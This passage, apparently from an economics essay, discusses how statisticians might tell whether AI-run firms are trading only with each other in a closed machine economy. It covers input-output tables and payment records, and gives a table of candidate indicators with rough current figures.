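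Statisticians could start with the tables that record what each industry buys from the others. But these tables group firms by what they make and don't show which ones are run by AI. Nobody can be sure, either, what a new robot will be making in ten years. Even firms that have traded only with each other for decades might later produce something for a person, such as a yacht for their owner.

Payment records also would not be enough to show whether AI firms were trading only with each other. Ling and colleagues treat money that returns to the payer as a sign of fake trade, but money would also return to the payer in a closed machine economy. Firms in that economy would deliver goods such as steel or robots in exchange, so statisticians would have to track the goods and find out who owned the firms.

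Some other measures are easier to collect, and a few already have rough figures:

| Measure | Latest figure | In a closed machine economy |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in AI firms from outside the AI sector | 44.8% of the total, 2021–2025 | None |
| Active agent wallets that receive another deposit within 30 days | About 90% | None that depend on people's money |
| x402 payments on Base that leave the payer's linked wallets | 15% | Nearly all, if the firms have separate owners |
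| Wages paid by AI firms and all their suppliers, as a share of sales | No figure | Zero |
| AI firms' sales that never lead to a human purchase | No figure | All |

Each of these measures could change for other reasons. Outside investment would fall, for example, if AI firms earned so much from human customers that they no longer needed to raise money. The fall would be a sign that AI firms were moving toward trading exclusively with each other only if they kept growing while their sales to people, and to the businesses that serve people, declined.
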